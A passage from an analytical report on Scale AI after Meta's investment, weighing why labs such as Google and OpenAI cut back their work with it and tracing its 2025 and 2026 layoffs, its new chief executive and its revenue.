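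That explanation is more credible because Forbes had reported before the deal that OpenAI was winding down its Scale work, and Reuters' sources said the same before the spokesperson did. It would be easy to doubt if it had first appeared after the deal, since it lets OpenAI avoid criticizing a competitor's purchase. Friar's remarks can also fit a gradual exit, in which OpenAI keeps using Scale for a while without giving it new projects.

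### Meta's stake, data quality or security

Meta's purchase best explains the timing. Google, Microsoft and xAI all seem to have pulled back in the same few days, although they had bought different work from Scale. If bad data had been the reason, they would more likely have left at different times, as each found problems in its own deliveries.

Five sources also told Reuters that labs competing with Meta feared their work with Scale would reveal their research priorities and plans. Customers often share unreleased products and their own data with the vendor. Because other vendors offered similar work, a client could decide not to take that risk even without believing that Scale would break its promises.

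Scale has since made a similar argument about China. In *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*, a post on the company's blog, Fenkell (2026) writes that Scale does not sell data to Chinese labs because training data reveal the priorities of the labs that order them and show where American AI is heading. Google could have given the same reason for not buying data from a company that Meta half owned.

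Scale's competitors described a sudden rush of business. Garrett Lord, chief executive of Handshake, said demand had "tripled overnight after the news". Manu Sharma of Labelbox expected customers leaving Scale to bring in hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of the year. Both had an interest in making the rush sound large, and neither figure shows how much work moved. But Lord and Sharma linked the new demand to Meta's purchase, not to complaints about Scale's data.

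Data quality is a better-supported reason for the slower changes that came before. OpenAI said it had decided over the previous six to 12 months that it needed more expertise than Scale could provide, as it moved to models that reason through problems and carry out tasks with little help. Metz reports that OpenAI relied increasingly on newer vendors such as Mercor. This is a complaint about quality in a broad sense, and it fits the former workers' claim that Scale didn't verify contributors' degrees, but OpenAI did not accuse Scale of delivering spam.

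The evidence doesn't show whether poor quality led Google to seek other vendors. Three of Reuters' sources said Google had been trying to use more vendors for over a year, or since before mid-2024. The Bulba spam began in 2023, so bad deliveries could have prompted the search. But a large buyer might also want several suppliers to get better prices or to keep work going if one fails.

Google planned to spend $200 million with Scale in 2025, a third more than the year before, which is harder to reconcile with a loss of trust. A client that had found its data full of spam would be unlikely to raise its spending that much unless it believed that Scale had fixed the problem or that other vendors were no better. Google could also have been relying less on Scale while paying it more, if its total spending on such data grew faster than its spending with Scale.

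There is no direct evidence that the open files drove any of these clients away. They began to leave before Business Insider's report, and nobody has shown that they already knew about the public links. Clients clearly cared about confidentiality, but they described a fear of Meta, not of outsiders who had the links. Brendan Foody of Mercor told Reuters that many labs wanted to hire their own data workers to keep their data secure. Mercor sells recruiting services that could help them do so.

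The reports of spam and open files may have made it harder for Scale to win these clients back. On 16 July, Droege told staff that the company's new structure would help it "win back customers that have slowed down work with us" (Fortune, 2025), so at least some clients were still holding back three weeks after the report on the files. They might have held back just as long without that report, since Meta still owned its stake. No client has publicly said that the lapses influenced its decision.

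### Staff cuts in July 2025

Scale cut about 200 full-time employees that day. It also reorganized its generative AI unit from 16 groups into five and, according to GovTech, stopped working with 500 contractors worldwide. Those contractors were probably not ordinary Outlier contributors, who were far more numerous.

In the memo quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Scale AI lays off 200 employees*, Droege attributed the layoffs to Scale expanding its generative AI capacity too quickly over the previous year and creating too many layers of management. He also mentioned "shifts in market demand", without naming Google or any other client. The expansion he described began around mid-2024, after the Bulba period, so it can't explain the spam there, but it suggests that Scale was still growing faster than it could organize itself a year later.

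Tom's Hardware gives Scale's staff as 900 at the start of July, based on the company's website. By that count, 200 jobs would have been 22% of the total, not 14%. If 200 jobs were 14% of the total, Scale had about 1,430 employees. That is close to the 1,500 reported in June, so the number on the website was probably out of date or left some employees out.

In September, Droege said in Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025) that Scale had "grown every single month since the deal happened". The business that builds AI applications for companies and governments was bringing in $200 million to $300 million, and he called the older data business "very, very large". Droege didn't specify in the published remarks what had grown each month. If it was revenue, Scale must have replaced whatever it lost from Google, which had planned to spend nearly $17 million a month. More work from Meta could have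 replaced much of that revenue, since the two companies had agreed to expand their business together.

Scale had also won a US Army contract worth $99 million and a Defense Department contract worth up to $100 million over its life. Even if Scale received the full amount of both, the total would only match what Google had planned to pay it in 2025 alone.

### A new chief executive and new customers

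Droege remained interim chief executive for more than a year. On 30 July 2026, Scale AI (2026) announced that Francis deSouza would take over on 10 August. He had been chief operating officer of Google Cloud and president of its security products, so he had experience in protecting customers' data and selling to large organizations. The company presented the appointment as part of its growth and named the oil company BP and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, as new customers.

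The same announcement called Wang chairman of Scale's board, and he was also Meta's chief AI officer. A lab that competes with Meta would therefore be giving its instructions to a vendor whose chairman ran AI work at Meta. The rules that Lennon and Levinson described might keep those instructions from him, but a client would have to trust Scale to enforce those rules against its own founder.

Axios' *Scale AI taps former Google Cloud executive as new CEO* (2026) took the choice of deSouza as a sign that Scale now saw itself mainly as a supplier of AI to businesses. The company expected its applications business to overtake its data business within 18 months, or by about January 2028. DeSouza said he expected demand for data labeling to keep growing and presented the applications as an addition to the data business.

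The forecast doesn't show whether the data business is healthy, because applications revenue could overtake data revenue even if data revenue is falling. Suppose data brought in $700 million a year and applications $300 million. Applications revenue would have to grow by 133% to catch up if data revenue held steady, but by only 67% if data revenue fell to $500 million. Scale has not published figures that would show whether its data revenue is falling.

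This change of business could reduce some of the risks in Scale's work for AI labs, since a hospital that buys a finished application doesn't necessarily need thousands of freelancers to read its instructions. But it also gives Scale other confidential material. Droege had mentioned a project to help doctors treat patients with rare conditions, and Scale's customers now include the law firm Simpson Thacher. A careless sharing setting could do more harm by exposing a patient's records or a legal client's papers than by exposing a manual for an old chatbot.

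### The December 2026 cuts

In early December 2026, Scale cut dozens of jobs from its frontier data team, which helps AI labs refine and test their models. Business Insider first reported the cuts on 3 December, and *Meta-Backed Scale AI Cuts Dozens of Frontier Data Jobs in Fresh Restructuring* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the news. Scale confirmed the restructuring but not the number of jobs. Its spokesperson, Joe Osborne, said the company was still investing in the business and wanted to serve AI labs and other companies better.

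Scale had about 1,300 full-time employees in mid-2026, according to Faisal. That is fewer than before the July 2025 cuts, but slightly more than the roughly 1,230 who should have remained after them. Scale therefore seems to have hired again, as Droege had said it would for its work with companies and governments. The December cuts were in the part of the company closest to its old clients. If they affected 50 people, they removed about 4% of the staff, far less than the year before.

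Faisal says this team works for labs "including OpenAI and Google", which would mean that both had returned, but the phrase may just describe the team's history. The article gives no date for a new contract and quotes neither lab. It also says that several longtime clients paused their business after Meta's deal, but not that any resumed it.

Stronger sources don't confirm that Google or OpenAI returned as customers. In July 2026, Scale AI said its data supported work at "many of the major frontier labs" but named none of them. Sina Finance's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026), a Chinese news item from 1 December about Scale's next finance chief, names the accounting firm EY, the Mayo Clinic, Meta and the Defense Department among Scale's customers, but not Google or OpenAI. The list is short and labs often keep their vendors secret, so this is only weak evidence that the two have stayed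 away.

Scale's revenue also won't show whether it is working for Google or OpenAI. The company is aiming for more than $1 billion in 2026, compared with $870 million in 2024. If Google paid nothing, other customers would have to spend at least $280 million more than they did in 2024. Growth in applications and extra orders from Meta could supply that money without any work for either lab.
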